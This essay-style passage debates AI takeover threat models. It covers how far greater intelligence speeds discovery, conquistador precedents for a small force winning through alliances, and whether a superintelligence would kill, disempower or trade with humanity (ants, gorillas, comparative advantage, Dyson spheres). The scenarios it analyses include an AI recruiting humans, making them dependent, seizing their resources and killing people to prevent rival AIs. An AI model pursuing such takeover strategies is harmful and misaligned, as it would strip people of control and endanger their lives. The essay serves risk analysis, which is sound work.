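Engineers who design air conditioners owe their advantage to centuries of experiments with pumps, thermometers and gases. The comparison therefore shows that superior knowledge can produce strategies the other side wouldn't recognise, but not that superior intelligence would. A superintelligence would start with everything people have published, so it would surprise us in this way only if it found further facts or combined known ones in ways nobody had thought of.

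The basic laws that govern everyday materials are now well established, which was not true in the eleventh century, so equally large surprises about those laws seem less likely. But we can know the laws without knowing all their consequences. Describing the exact quantum state of 28 electrons, with only ten possible positions in each direction, takes about 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations and test the results in a laboratory. Nobody knows how many undiscovered drugs, materials and weapons are possible under the laws we already know.

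### Thought and experiment

In mathematics, researchers can make discoveries by thought alone, and results from late 2026 show that people had left a great deal undiscovered. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Many results about which problems are hard for computers had relied on it or on a stronger version. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that the proof was machine-checked. In November, an AI system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the advantages of quantum computers. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to the Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

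Neither result needed a new measurement. Researchers had widely assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and it was false, so other supposed limits on what a superintelligence could do may also be wrong. The limit on predicting pinball is much more reliable, because it follows from geometry and the size of an atom.

These discoveries are easier for people to check than the air conditioner. A computer can check a proof line by line before anyone relies on it, and researchers found simpler proofs of OpenAI's result within days. Someone shown the drawing of an air conditioner would have to build one to find out whether it worked.

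AI can also speed up sciences that depend on laboratories, if the laboratories have already produced enough data. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) counts protein folding among Google DeepMind's breakthroughs with AI. DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which can save researchers months of work. But it learned from shapes that laboratories had determined over about half a century.

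In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether an AI can rediscover known scientific breakthroughs on its own. An AI that passed would show how much people could have worked out earlier from the evidence they had. It would still rely on evidence gathered by earlier observers, as Einstein relied on observations of Mercury's orbit.

The British research agency ARIA tested whether AI can discover laws by running its own experiments. In ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), a system called Albert explored five virtual worlds, each with about five laws unlike those on Earth. It had three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours. One part of the system proposed theories and experiments, another chose which to try, and a third carried them out. ARIA tested each AI model three times in each world and counted the best attempt.

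The most capable models found some of the laws but not all. GPT-5.5 found all five in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics. These models date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better. The test was also easier than real science in that its simulated instruments worked instantly and never broke.

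In a real laboratory, waiting for results limits how much faster thinking can help. If a share *f* of a project's time goes on thinking, and an AI thinks *s* times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If a ten-year project is 80% thinking and 20% waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast would finish it in about two years, and no further increase in speed would bring it below two. If half the time is spent waiting for experiments, the project would still take five years.

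A better thinker could also get by with fewer experiments, much as Claude Opus 5.5 needed less computing time than the experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study. An AI with enough equipment could run many experiments at once. But some experiments can't be hurried. Finding out whether a drug causes harm after ten years takes ten years, unless someone finds an early sign that reliably predicts the harm.

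Software is much closer to mathematics than to medicine because an AI can test a program in seconds on the computers it already uses. Its advantage over people could therefore grow quickly in hacking and slowly in biology. To develop new physical technology, an AI would also have to order materials and use equipment, which would give people a chance to notice. In *That Alien Message*, the humans plan in secret for a very long time, but they still need an alien to mix the vials. Researchers are now connecting AI systems to automated laboratories, which could remove the need for a helper.

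## What conquests and imagined invasions show

An AI that needed people to order materials and run machines might be able to recruit them, as Hernán Cortés recruited tens of thousands of allies in Mexico. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo used the three conquerors to argue that a small AI could take over the world without godlike technology. Kokotajlo was then at AI Impacts and now leads the AI Futures Project.

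Kokotajlo was replying to people such as Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. As he understood them, they thought an AI could take over only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined, so it would have to start with the resources of a country like China or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. He answered that a few hundred Europeans had defeated empires of millions with only modest advantages, even though they knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves. He isn't a historian, and he called the cases suggestive rather than proof.

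### Three conquests

Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. He took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs' island capital. His expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him. He defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The Aztecs then drove him out of the city with heavy losses. He came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and captured the city, which had between 80,000 and 300,000 defenders.

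Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, after an epidemic had swept through it and as a civil war was ending. The emperor Atahualpa, who had just defeated his brother, agreed to a meeting. Pizarro ambushed him there, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. The Spaniards continued to rule through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital.

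The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque wanted to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. In 1513 he attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed to take it, so Kokotajlo overstates his success in writing that he had completed the plan by that year.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1513 |
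| Europeans | about 500, later 1,000 | 168, later more | usually about 1,000 |
| Enemy weapons | no steel, horses or guns | no steel, horses or guns | gunpowder, sometimes more cannons than he had |
| Epidemic | smallpox, during the war | before he arrived | played no part |
| Divisions he used | peoples who resented Aztec rule | a civil war | local conflicts |
| What he took | the Aztec capital and empire | the Inca empire | strategic ports |

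Spaniards were at most about one in eighty of the attackers at the final siege of Tenochtitlan, so the two sides may have been roughly equal in numbers. The puzzle is how 500 strangers came to lead such a large army.

### Weapons, horses and ships

Kokotajlo thinks technology was necessary for the conquest but not enough. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. They would have known the country far better than he did, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered it. This is a guess, and the warriors would also have lacked Cortés's standing as an envoy from a distant empire.

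Guns made less difference than people imagine. According to Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Cortés's men mostly fought with swords because their guns took two minutes to reload. Many Spaniards also swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

One reader of the essay pointed out that European foot soldiers had taken centuries to learn how to stop a cavalry charge, and the Aztecs and Incas did not have that long. After reading more history, Kokotajlo ranked horses first among the Spanish technologies in Mexico, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He wondered whether ships should rank even higher, because the boats a Spanish shipbuilder made for the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been necessary for victory. The Aztecs learned quickly from their defeats, but they never mastered the long pike,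 which was probably their best hope against cavalry.

Another reader cited a military historian who puts Native American weapons thousands of years behind those of farming societies in Europe and Asia. If that is right, the Spanish advantage in America was more than modest. Still, it didn't make the Spanish invincible, since Cortés nearly lost his whole force several times. Albuquerque's conquests are better evidence that a modest advantage can be enough, because his enemies had cannons too. But he took ports, which is much easier than ruling the countries behind them.

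### The argument over disease

Matthew Barnett, the AI researcher who distrusts most analogies for AI risk, replied that disease was the main cause of the American conquests. The Incas' civil war began after smallpox had killed their emperor and his heir. In Mexico, smallpox wrecked the Aztec chain of command. Barnett accepted that small groups sometimes take over large areas, but he denied that small military or strategic advantages are often enough by themselves to do this.

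Kokotajlo answered that Albuquerque succeeded without any help from disease. He also argued that if the conquests suggest a small force can take over a region 10,000 times its size, but disease had already destroyed 90% of the region's strength, they still show that a small force can take over a region 1,000 times its size in a time of chaos, and such times are common in history.

Barnett thought the calculation underestimated what disease does to a society. When most people are dying, the survivors can't organise, so a 90% fall in population may destroy far more than 90% of a state's power. Another reader summarised his position as a loss of 99.9% or more of that power. By Kokotajlo's numbers, that would leave the region at most ten times as strong as the invaders.

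Kokotajlo then questioned the death toll, saying only about half the population had died by the time of the conquests. The Black Death was comparably deadly in Europe, but as far as he knew, no small band of adventurers had taken over a European state because of it. Barnett accepted a figure of 40% for the Aztecs, but added that many survivors were too sick to fight or farm, and that famine followed.

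Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that caveat after reading three long history books. Before starting the first, he published predictions, including an 80% chance that he would conclude Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease. He later concluded that the chance was above 10% and might even have been above 50%. But he was judging his own predictions, and the first book dated from the nineteenth century. By Barnett's account, historians didn't take disease seriously as the main cause until the 1960s.

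The timing in Mexico supports Kokotajlo. Smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had allied with the city of Tlaxcala and taken Moctezuma hostage. How much power this gave him is less certain, because Cortés was the source for much of the story and wanted the Spanish king to believe he already ruled Mexico. The Inca case is weaker evidence against Barnett, because the epidemic apparently started the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

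Disease may also have helped the Spaniards after the fighting. Cortés's allies outnumbered the Spaniards by at least eighty to one and could have turned on them. But epidemics kept killing the allies as well as the Aztecs, and Barnett noted that only the Spaniards prospered afterwards.

### Local powers and their own wars

In his talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can use a small victory to win allies, who may include defeated enemies, and take them into the next battle. In India in 1757, for example, Robert Clive of the East India Company won the battle of Plassey after Mir Jafar, a commander on the other side, had agreed to betray his ruler.

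Many historians would put the local peoples at the centre of the story. A comment under the talk cites Matthew Restall's book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to say that the rival peoples of Mexico looked for allies against each other, and especially against the strongest power. To Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, Cortés was a useful recruit. The comment adds that for years after their victory the Spaniards ruled through local elites and collected tribute through existing systems.

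Another critic, who recommended Restall's book to Kokotajlo, argued that these men overthrew two fairly new and very unpopular empires rather than conquering America, and that most people came under real Spanish control only much later. Kokotajlo replied that the important moment is when people lose their last realistic chance to throw the invaders out, which may come long before the invaders control daily life. His definition is more useful for thinking about AI, because someone who can no longer switch a system off has lost control of it, even if nothing else has changed yet.

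Local divisions don't explain why the Spaniards won, because the Spaniards were divided too. A clever local ruler might have set Cortés against the men who came to arrest him. Kokotajlo found the Spaniards' victory puzzling and attributed it partly to their skill at diplomacy. Geography probably helped too, since Spain could keep sending soldiers across the Atlantic while nobody in Mexico could attack Spain.

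Kokotajlo concludes that AIs might take over while competing fiercely with each other, so rival AIs may not keep one another in check. The European powers were rivals in the late nineteenth century, but they still divided most of Africa by negotiating among themselves.

### Experience

Kokotajlo's own explanation is technology and what he calls cunning, which he thinks came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for generations. Pizarro spoke to Cortés before setting out, while the Incas did not know what had happened to the Aztecs. The Incas let Pizarro pass their forts, walked unarmed into his ambush and then obeyed their emperor's orders while Pizarro held him captive.

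The geographer Jared Diamond attributed the Spaniards' knowledge of such tricks to their books, but Pizarro couldn't read, and the Aztecs, who had writing, lost their emperor in the same way. The Incas also understood deception well, but they had never met invaders like these.

If experience was decisive, the conquests are weaker evidence for the victory claim than they appear. Both sides were human, and Cortés wasn't cleverer than Moctezuma in the way that a superintelligence would be cleverer than us. The conquests show what better equipment, experience and luck can do, so the victory claim still needs an argument that greater intelligence would bring the same benefits. Kokotajlo admits that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that intelligence might substitute for it. An AI would also know the histories of Cortés and Pizarro, but so do we, whereas Atahualpa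 did not.

### Failed expeditions, Africa and Japan

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases for their outcome. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find similar stories from around the same time, and found Albuquerque after a short search. Three such Iberian conquests within a few decades are unlikely to be pure luck. But he was searching for another successful conqueror, so his search doesn't show how many others failed.

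When someone asked about failures after his talk, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He said Cortés and Pizarro had nearly done the same, and that there were no other empires as large as the Aztecs' and the Incas' for the Spaniards to fail against. The last independent Maya kingdom, however, held out until 1697. The Maya had no single ruler to capture, and the critic who recommended Restall thought this made them more resilient. Portugal gained nothing in China or Japan comparable to its ports in India.

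Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century. Barnett saw this as evidence that disease mattered, because Africans had immunity to the illnesses that killed Native Americans, while tropical diseases killed Europeans until they had quinine. A parasite spread by flies also killed their horses, and steamships later gave them another way inland. Kokotajlo replied that this fits his view, since it means African armies were not what kept Europeans out. That may underrate those armies, since many had iron weapons and some had cavalry and guns. In any case, an advantage that wins a war in one environment may be useless in another.

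Japan shows that the weaker side can catch up. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports. Japan built a modern army and industry within a few decades, and no Western power colonised it. Its government did fall in 1868, but to Japanese opponents. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argues that the technological gap was no smaller than in Mexico, and that the Japanese escaped because they were not at a disadvantage in experience. They did know how Britain had defeated China in the Opium War. They also had years to adapt, and the foreigners wanted trade more than territory.

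### What would carry over to AI

The conquests refute the idea that a takeover requires starting with more power than everyone else combined. How much further the comparison to AI holds depends on which feature made the conquests succeed.

If technology was decisive, an AI would need better weapons, and developing them takes equipment and time for experiments. Kokotajlo thinks better software might be enough, such as software that pilots drones, breaks into computers and analyses military intelligence. In his talk he suggested a rifle that fires only when a camera shows it will hit. None of this would be as strange to a modern army as horses were to the Aztecs, but an AI could still win battles by using similar weapons much better than its opponents.

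If alliances were decisive, an AI would need divisions among people and something to offer one side. Kokotajlo describes a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers become the real rulers. Resources change sides in such a conflict, as titotal suspected when considering whether odds chess resembles the real world. The best defence would then be political, with people refusing help that makes them dependent even when a rival accepts it. They might have what looks like an excellent reason to accept, as Tlaxcala did.

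If disease was decisive, we can learn little about strategy or diplomacy from the conquests. Barnett concluded that people should study whether an AI could create a pandemic. He argued that a tribe with primitive technology could have taken over the world if it had been immune to a disease that was killing everybody else. An AI would be immune to every human disease, but a pandemic would kill the people who keep its power stations running. The conquistadors had less of this problem because they could get more people from Spain.

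All three conquests were also regional. One reader of the talk asked why nobody has ruled the whole world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Another replied that large empires before modern times seem to have stopped growing at roughly 60 million people. The Mongols reached about 110 million and then split in a war of succession. Kokotajlo attributed this limit to slow communication, language barriers and the loss of unity that comes with size. An AI made of identical copies might suffer less from these problems, but the history of conquest provides no example of this.

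### Choices for the weaker side

Even with five centuries of hindsight, it is unclear what Moctezuma should have done. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* considers several options. Killing Cortés would have delayed the Spaniards but might have led to a worse invasion. An early alliance with them might have saved lives. Tlaxcala, which did ally with them, gained exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms, though these privileges may have harmed other local peoples. One reader thought a quick alliance was clearly the best choice. The author replied that the Spaniards wanted gold and forced labour more than trade, and that the Aztecs had no easy way of knowing this.

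The essay also compares the Māori of New Zealand with Aboriginal Australians. Britain colonised both, and both lost most of their land, but the Māori kept more of theirs and had more legal recognition. Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi with many Māori chiefs, although the chiefs gave up much more authority in the English version than in the Māori one. In Australia, Britain treated the land as belonging to nobody.

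Several differences might explain this. The Māori had quickly acquired guns through trade and built strong fortifications, and in several battles they held off larger British forces. They also had chiefs the British could negotiate with and goods the British wanted to buy. The British settled New Zealand about fifty years after Australia, when the treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become a scandal and a humanitarian movement had grown in Britain. The stronger side's values therefore mattered as well as the weaker side's strength.

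The essay draws advice from these cases for anyone who meets a stronger power, such as copying its technology, staying united, learning how it thinks and making clear that a fight would bring it heavy losses. The essay relies partly on a novel about the Aztecs and on conversations with AI models, so its history needs checking. The advice is sensible but hard to follow once the stronger power has arrived. For example, only two years passed between Cortés's landing and the fall of the Aztec capital, which was too little time for people in Mexico to learn to breed horses or make steel.

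### Aliens on their way

Imagined invasions, such as that of Wells's Martians, can't show that an AI would win. Those who use them are usually arguing either that a stronger enemy may have weapons nobody has thought of or that people are doing too little to prepare.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the point about weapons in their book with a scene in which Aztecs confidently await the Spanish ships, not knowing that guns exist. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* and Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* both take the scene to show that an AI might have more advanced ways to kill us than we understand. Quirk places it beside the book's story of an ancient blacksmith learning to build a refrigerator. The Aztecs' defeat really happened, so it is better evidence than an invented one. But guns are a poor example, because they had little to do with the outcome. Horses, boats on the lake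 and the Spaniards' kidnapping of their host, Moctezuma, were greater threats.

The Spectator's reviewer also noticed that sceptics in the book's stories tend to mock a wiser, more worried character and then die horribly soon afterwards. An author can always make the sceptic wrong. For each lookout who was right about an invasion, many others may have raised the alarm over merchant ships.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superior alien civilization emailing humanity to warn that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years. Humanity sends back an automatic out-of-office reply. The comparison is about preparation, so it doesn't depend on what the aliens want or how a war with them would go. People would drop nearly everything else to prepare for the arrival of anything that powerful, and Russell thinks the prospect of superhuman AI deserves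 a similar response.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said of AI in The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023) that it was as if aliens had already landed and people hadn't quite realised "because they speak very good English". A system that talks like a person doesn't look like an invader, so people may not see any need to prepare. According to its abstract, his talk *Living with Alien Beings* speculates about why the public isn't more frightened.

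By late 2026 Hinton was emphasising how little time was left. "Now we're creating alien beings," he told the Guardian in October, and said that people had only a couple of years to adapt. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was also answering Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, and Huang objected that the figure had no basis in science. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The bus comparison supports caution only for someone who already accepts a probability of about that size, and neither it nor the alien comparison gives a reason to accept one.

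Constantin reports that Hinton and about 400 other scientists signed a letter calling for a global organisation to decide how securely developers must contain models that can hack, and to keep a list of escapes. In a November interview, Hinton complained that people were making far too little effort to work out "how we can share the planet with a super-intelligent AI" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). Unlike Russell's aliens, an AI arrives only if people build it, so they could also prepare by delaying it, and Hinton wants to slow development.

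Moctezuma listened to his messengers, who reported on Cortés from the time the Spaniards landed. Kokotajlo was surprised by how good their information was. They could describe the Spaniards and their animals, but they couldn't tell Moctezuma what the Spaniards would do once he let them into the city. The Japanese had a better warning, because they could study what had already happened to China.

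## Whether a stronger mind would treat people as people treat ants

Cortés and Pizarro wanted tribute and labour as well as gold, so they needed some of the people they conquered to survive. Builders don't need the ants on a building site for anything. If a superintelligence saw people the way builders see ants, losing to it could be worse than losing to the Spaniards.

### Harm without hatred

The indifference claim assumes very little about the AI. If it could achieve more of its goal with land, energy or materials that people need to live, gives no weight to their survival, and can't be stopped, it will take what it can use. People will then die even though the AI never wanted them dead. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares quotes Yudkowsky's line that you are "made of atoms which it can use for something else".

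A critic has to show that the AI would care about people at least a little, that it would gain more by leaving them alone, or that people could stop it. Showing that it would have no reason to hate us is not enough. Uncertainty about its goal doesn't help the critic much either, since Omohundro's argument about resources applies to almost any goal.

Builders kill ants as a side effect, but MIRI expects a superintelligence to kill people deliberately as well. A television presenter who interviewed Soares in 2026 gave an example that fits this better. According to Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, she said that when she finds an ant in her kitchen, she kills it and puts down poison to keep others out. Like the builder, she doesn't hate the ant, but she kills it deliberately because she doesn't want it there. However, people who poison ants in the kitchen rarely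 try to kill every ant in the neighbourhood.

### Ants or gorillas

Bostrom and Russell compare humanity to gorillas rather than ants. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas themselves, and that our fate would likewise come to depend on a superintelligence. Russell calls this "the gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible*. In a passage the NZ Herald quoted, he writes that gorillas have "essentially no future" beyond what people allow them.

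The ant comparison is a prediction about how an AI would treat us, while the gorilla comparison is only about who would be in control. People are not indifferent to gorillas. Some hunt them illegally and others work to preserve them, as WUNC (2014) pointed out in an article on Bostrom's book. Even if an AI were as fond of us as conservationists are of gorillas, we would still depend on its staying that way. Evidence that an AI is kind would therefore weaken the ant comparison without solving Russell's gorilla problem.

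The example of gorillas also suggests that the gap in intelligence need not be as large as the one between people and ants. A gorilla's brain is about a third the size of ours and has much the same parts, yet gorillas have no control over what happens to their forests.

In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, the commentator Mike Brock (2026) objects that the gorilla comparison makes listeners picture helplessness without showing what would cause it. He asks which of the animal's properties people are attributing to the software, and how an AI's accomplishments would give it power over people who oppose it. He is right that the gorilla comparison, like the ant one, assumes that the AI would win.

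### How other animals have fared

People bear no ill will towards most animals, but some have done much better than others:

| Animal | What people want | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ants | land to build on, and clean kitchens | quadrillions still alive |
| Passenger pigeons | their meat and their forests | extinct since 1914, after numbering in the billions |
| Gorillas | forest land and meat, but also living gorillas | critically endangered, though some populations are growing under protection |
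| Horses | transport, until engines replaced them, and company | far fewer than a century ago in many rich countries, but still common |
| Chickens | meat and eggs | more than 20 billion alive, most of them on farms |
| Malaria mosquitoes | an end to malaria | gone from some regions, and researchers are working on ways to eliminate whole species |

Builders kill many ants through indifference but have never threatened ants in general, because ants are small, breed quickly and thrive in places where nobody builds. Taken literally, the comparison implies that an indifferent AI would kill some people and leave most of them alone. But large numbers are not enough to protect a species when someone wants both the animals and the land they live on, as the extinction of the passenger pigeon shows. Humans are also more like gorillas than ants in the relevant ways, because we are large, breed slowly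 and need breathable air, farmland and mild temperatures. How many of us survived would depend on how much of the planet the AI changed.

The choice of animal therefore largely determines the conclusion. The outcomes in the table depend on whether people have a use for the animal, whether they need its habitat and whether enough of them care about it. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have a use for humans, need their habitat or care about them.

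Being useful doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Rise for Animals, an animal rights group, fears that AI might breed and slaughter humans as people do farm animals, which it considers more frightening than extinction. There are so many chickens only because people eat them and their eggs. But an AI doesn't need to eat, and it is hard to think of anything it would want from billions of captive humans that it couldn't get more easily another way.

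### Why people don't trade with ants

Some people hope that an AI would trade with us rather than kill us. A common retort is that we don't trade with ants, which suggests that ants have nothing to offer that people couldn't simply take. Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2023) thinks this is the wrong explanation for why we don't trade with them. She lists many jobs ants could do for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue into cracks and checking walls for leaks. We can't get this work by force, because killing ants yields only their dirt and a few crumbs.

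She also estimates what it would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. Foraging ants usually collect more than they eat, so she raises the wage to $5 to tempt them away. For the work they would do, she uses a colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5-kilogram animal in three weeks:

1,500 g / 21 days ≈ 70 g a day

The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than that, so the ants could clean it for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. These are guesses, but the estimate of how much the ants can collect is probably too low, since a wild colony that eats 2 kilograms a day has to collect at least that much.

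Grace concludes that the real obstacle to trading with ants is communication. People can't tell ants which jobs they want done or that they would pay, and ants may not have the memory to keep a promise. Without these problems, even a very simple deal would benefit both sides, such as honey in the garden for ants that leave the house. Hanson gave the same explanation in 1998. AI systems can talk to us, so in this respect we are much better off than ants. An AI might have many ideas that we could never understand, but Grace points out that we wouldn't need them to understand an offer like "go over there and we won't kill you".

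Grace admits that we might be worse off than ants in another way, because ants can do things that people can't, whereas an AI might eventually do everything better than we do. She doesn't expect this to happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, so people might remain useful in some jobs for a while.

Communication makes a deal possible, but the stronger side still doesn't have to offer one. Grace notes that people have used ants to control farm pests since about the year 400, without the ants' agreement. A commenter in a discussion titled *Comparative advantage and AI* argued that people will soon be able to kill every mosquito, and might do it even if they could trade with them. Killing them all would avoid having to enforce a treaty every summer.

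### When taking pays better than trading

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in reply to Grace. He assumes an AI that doesn't care about people at all and gives several reasons why it would not leave them alone.

One is energy. Soares recalls that burning all the living things on a square metre of the Earth would release about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day, though he hasn't checked the figure in years. An indifferent AI would take even this small amount as long as collecting it used less energy than it yielded. The AI might also surround the sun with a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of collectors that captures nearly all its light, which would freeze the Earth.

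A superintelligence might also kill people because, having built one superintelligence, they might build a second, which could be a real threat to the first. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever. The researcher Carl Shulman disagreed in the comments, writing that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, because running the guards would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

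Soares answers the objection that people haven't killed all the cows by saying that we don't yet know how to turn the same matter into something more useful. Horses became much rarer once people had cars. He thinks an AI with good enough technology would rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that doesn't need to be paid.

Those who expect trade to protect us often appeal to *comparative advantage*, a principle associated with the economist David Ricardo. It holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky works through an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

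| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Production with trade | 15 hot dogs, 60 buns | 45 hot dogs |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its advantage is bigger in buns, so it makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hot dogs. The trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

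That hour is Freedonia's only reason not to invade Sylvania. Suppose Sylvania's fields would save Freedonia two hours of work and take less than one hour of work to seize. Freedonia would then do better to invade. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of America, where the land could be worth more to the settlers than anything its inhabitants would sell them. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* states explicitly that you don't have to trade with people if you can force them to work or take what they own.

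Trade might not protect people even if the AI never used force. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not whether the pay is enough to live on. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* adds that it doesn't determine how the two sides share the gains. A horse could still pull a cart after lorries were invented, but the work was often worth less than the hay it ate. People need land and energy to grow food, and an AI that could make better use of both might outbid them.

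Comparative advantage is therefore a reason for hope only while people can defend what they have. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* likewise concludes that trade adds no security for anyone who lacks other guarantees. Grace showed that a weaker creature may have something to sell, but people would also need to be able to deter theft.

### What a trillionth would buy

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, gave the most important reply to Soares in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, not 99%. In lectures in Toronto in November, he still warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

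Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everybody. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, a very small loss in the long run. A tiny preference for keeping people alive or for killing them could therefore decide which it does. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature or respecting gods they don't believe in.

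Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight concerns a similar sum. The Earth's share of the sun's light is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere as large as its orbit. If *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the sun, this is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or a little less than half a billionth. The French businessman Bernard Arnault had $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77. Yudkowsky observes that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. In the same way, an AI that doesn't care about people won't leave a gap in its Dyson sphere for them.

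This refutes the argument that we would be safe simply because the solar system is big, but not Christiano's view that the AI might care about us a little. A reader of the version titled *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* complained that Yudkowsky had taken on a weak argument and ignored Christiano's stronger one. Yudkowsky does say that his point is narrow and that Arnault could spend $77 on something if he wanted to. Arnault has given large sums to rebuild Notre-Dame, a cause he cares about.

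The sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so it is possible to work out what different amounts of concern would pay for:

| Use | Power in trillions of watts | Share of the sun's output, in trillionths |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 170,000 | 450 |
| One trillionth of the sun's output | 380 | 1 |
| Everything people now use energy for | about 20 | 0.05 |
| Keeping eight billion human bodies running | 0.8 | 0.002 |

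If an AI had only our sun and gave people a trillionth of its output, Earth would get far less sunlight than it does now. That share could still feed everyone. Even if crops turned just 1% of the light into food, they would need only 80 trillion watts, which is less than a trillionth of the sun's output. But people would have to live in something like a greenhouse on a frozen planet. If the AI controlled more than about 450 stars like the sun, a trillionth of their output would be enough to replace all the sunlight Earth receives now.

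Christiano thinks there are more likely reasons for an AI to kill everyone than a complete lack of concern. If several AIs were at war, one that stopped to protect people for a few weeks might lose to one that didn't. A fairly weak AI might kill people during a takeover because it had no other way to control them. Some AIs might want the Earth in particular, or dislike humans. In these cases sparing people could require the AI to give up much more than a trillionth of what it wants, so an AI that cared a little about people might still kill them.

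Soares agreed that his post was only about an AI with no concern at all. He doubts that an AI would have even a little of the right kind of concern, and thinks giving it some is almost as hard as giving it human values in full. Christiano finds such confidence strange, because the only highly intelligent species we know does care slightly about weaker creatures, and he expects most minds to have preferences messy enough to include some kindness. One species is very little evidence about minds in general, but near-certainty that an AI would have no kindness still seems hard to justify.

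In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that cares a little about humans can still go wrong in many ways. An AI that wanted people to get their wishes might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. It might also preserve humans but edit them to suit its taste, much as even people who love nature might remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, if they could.

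These examples give more reason to doubt that the future would be good than to expect everyone to die, since people survive in several of them. An AI that cared what people thought of its help could also ask them first, which would rule out many of the worst mistakes.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes survival of this kind as a likely outcome. AIs with slight goodwill would keep humanity going on a tiny share of the universe's resources, and people would never decide anything important again. Most people would think this much better than extinction. Soares cares mainly about what humanity could do with the rest of the universe, so the difference matters less to him. Shulman objected that people who mainly want their families to live deserve to know whether a warning is about extinction or disempowerment.

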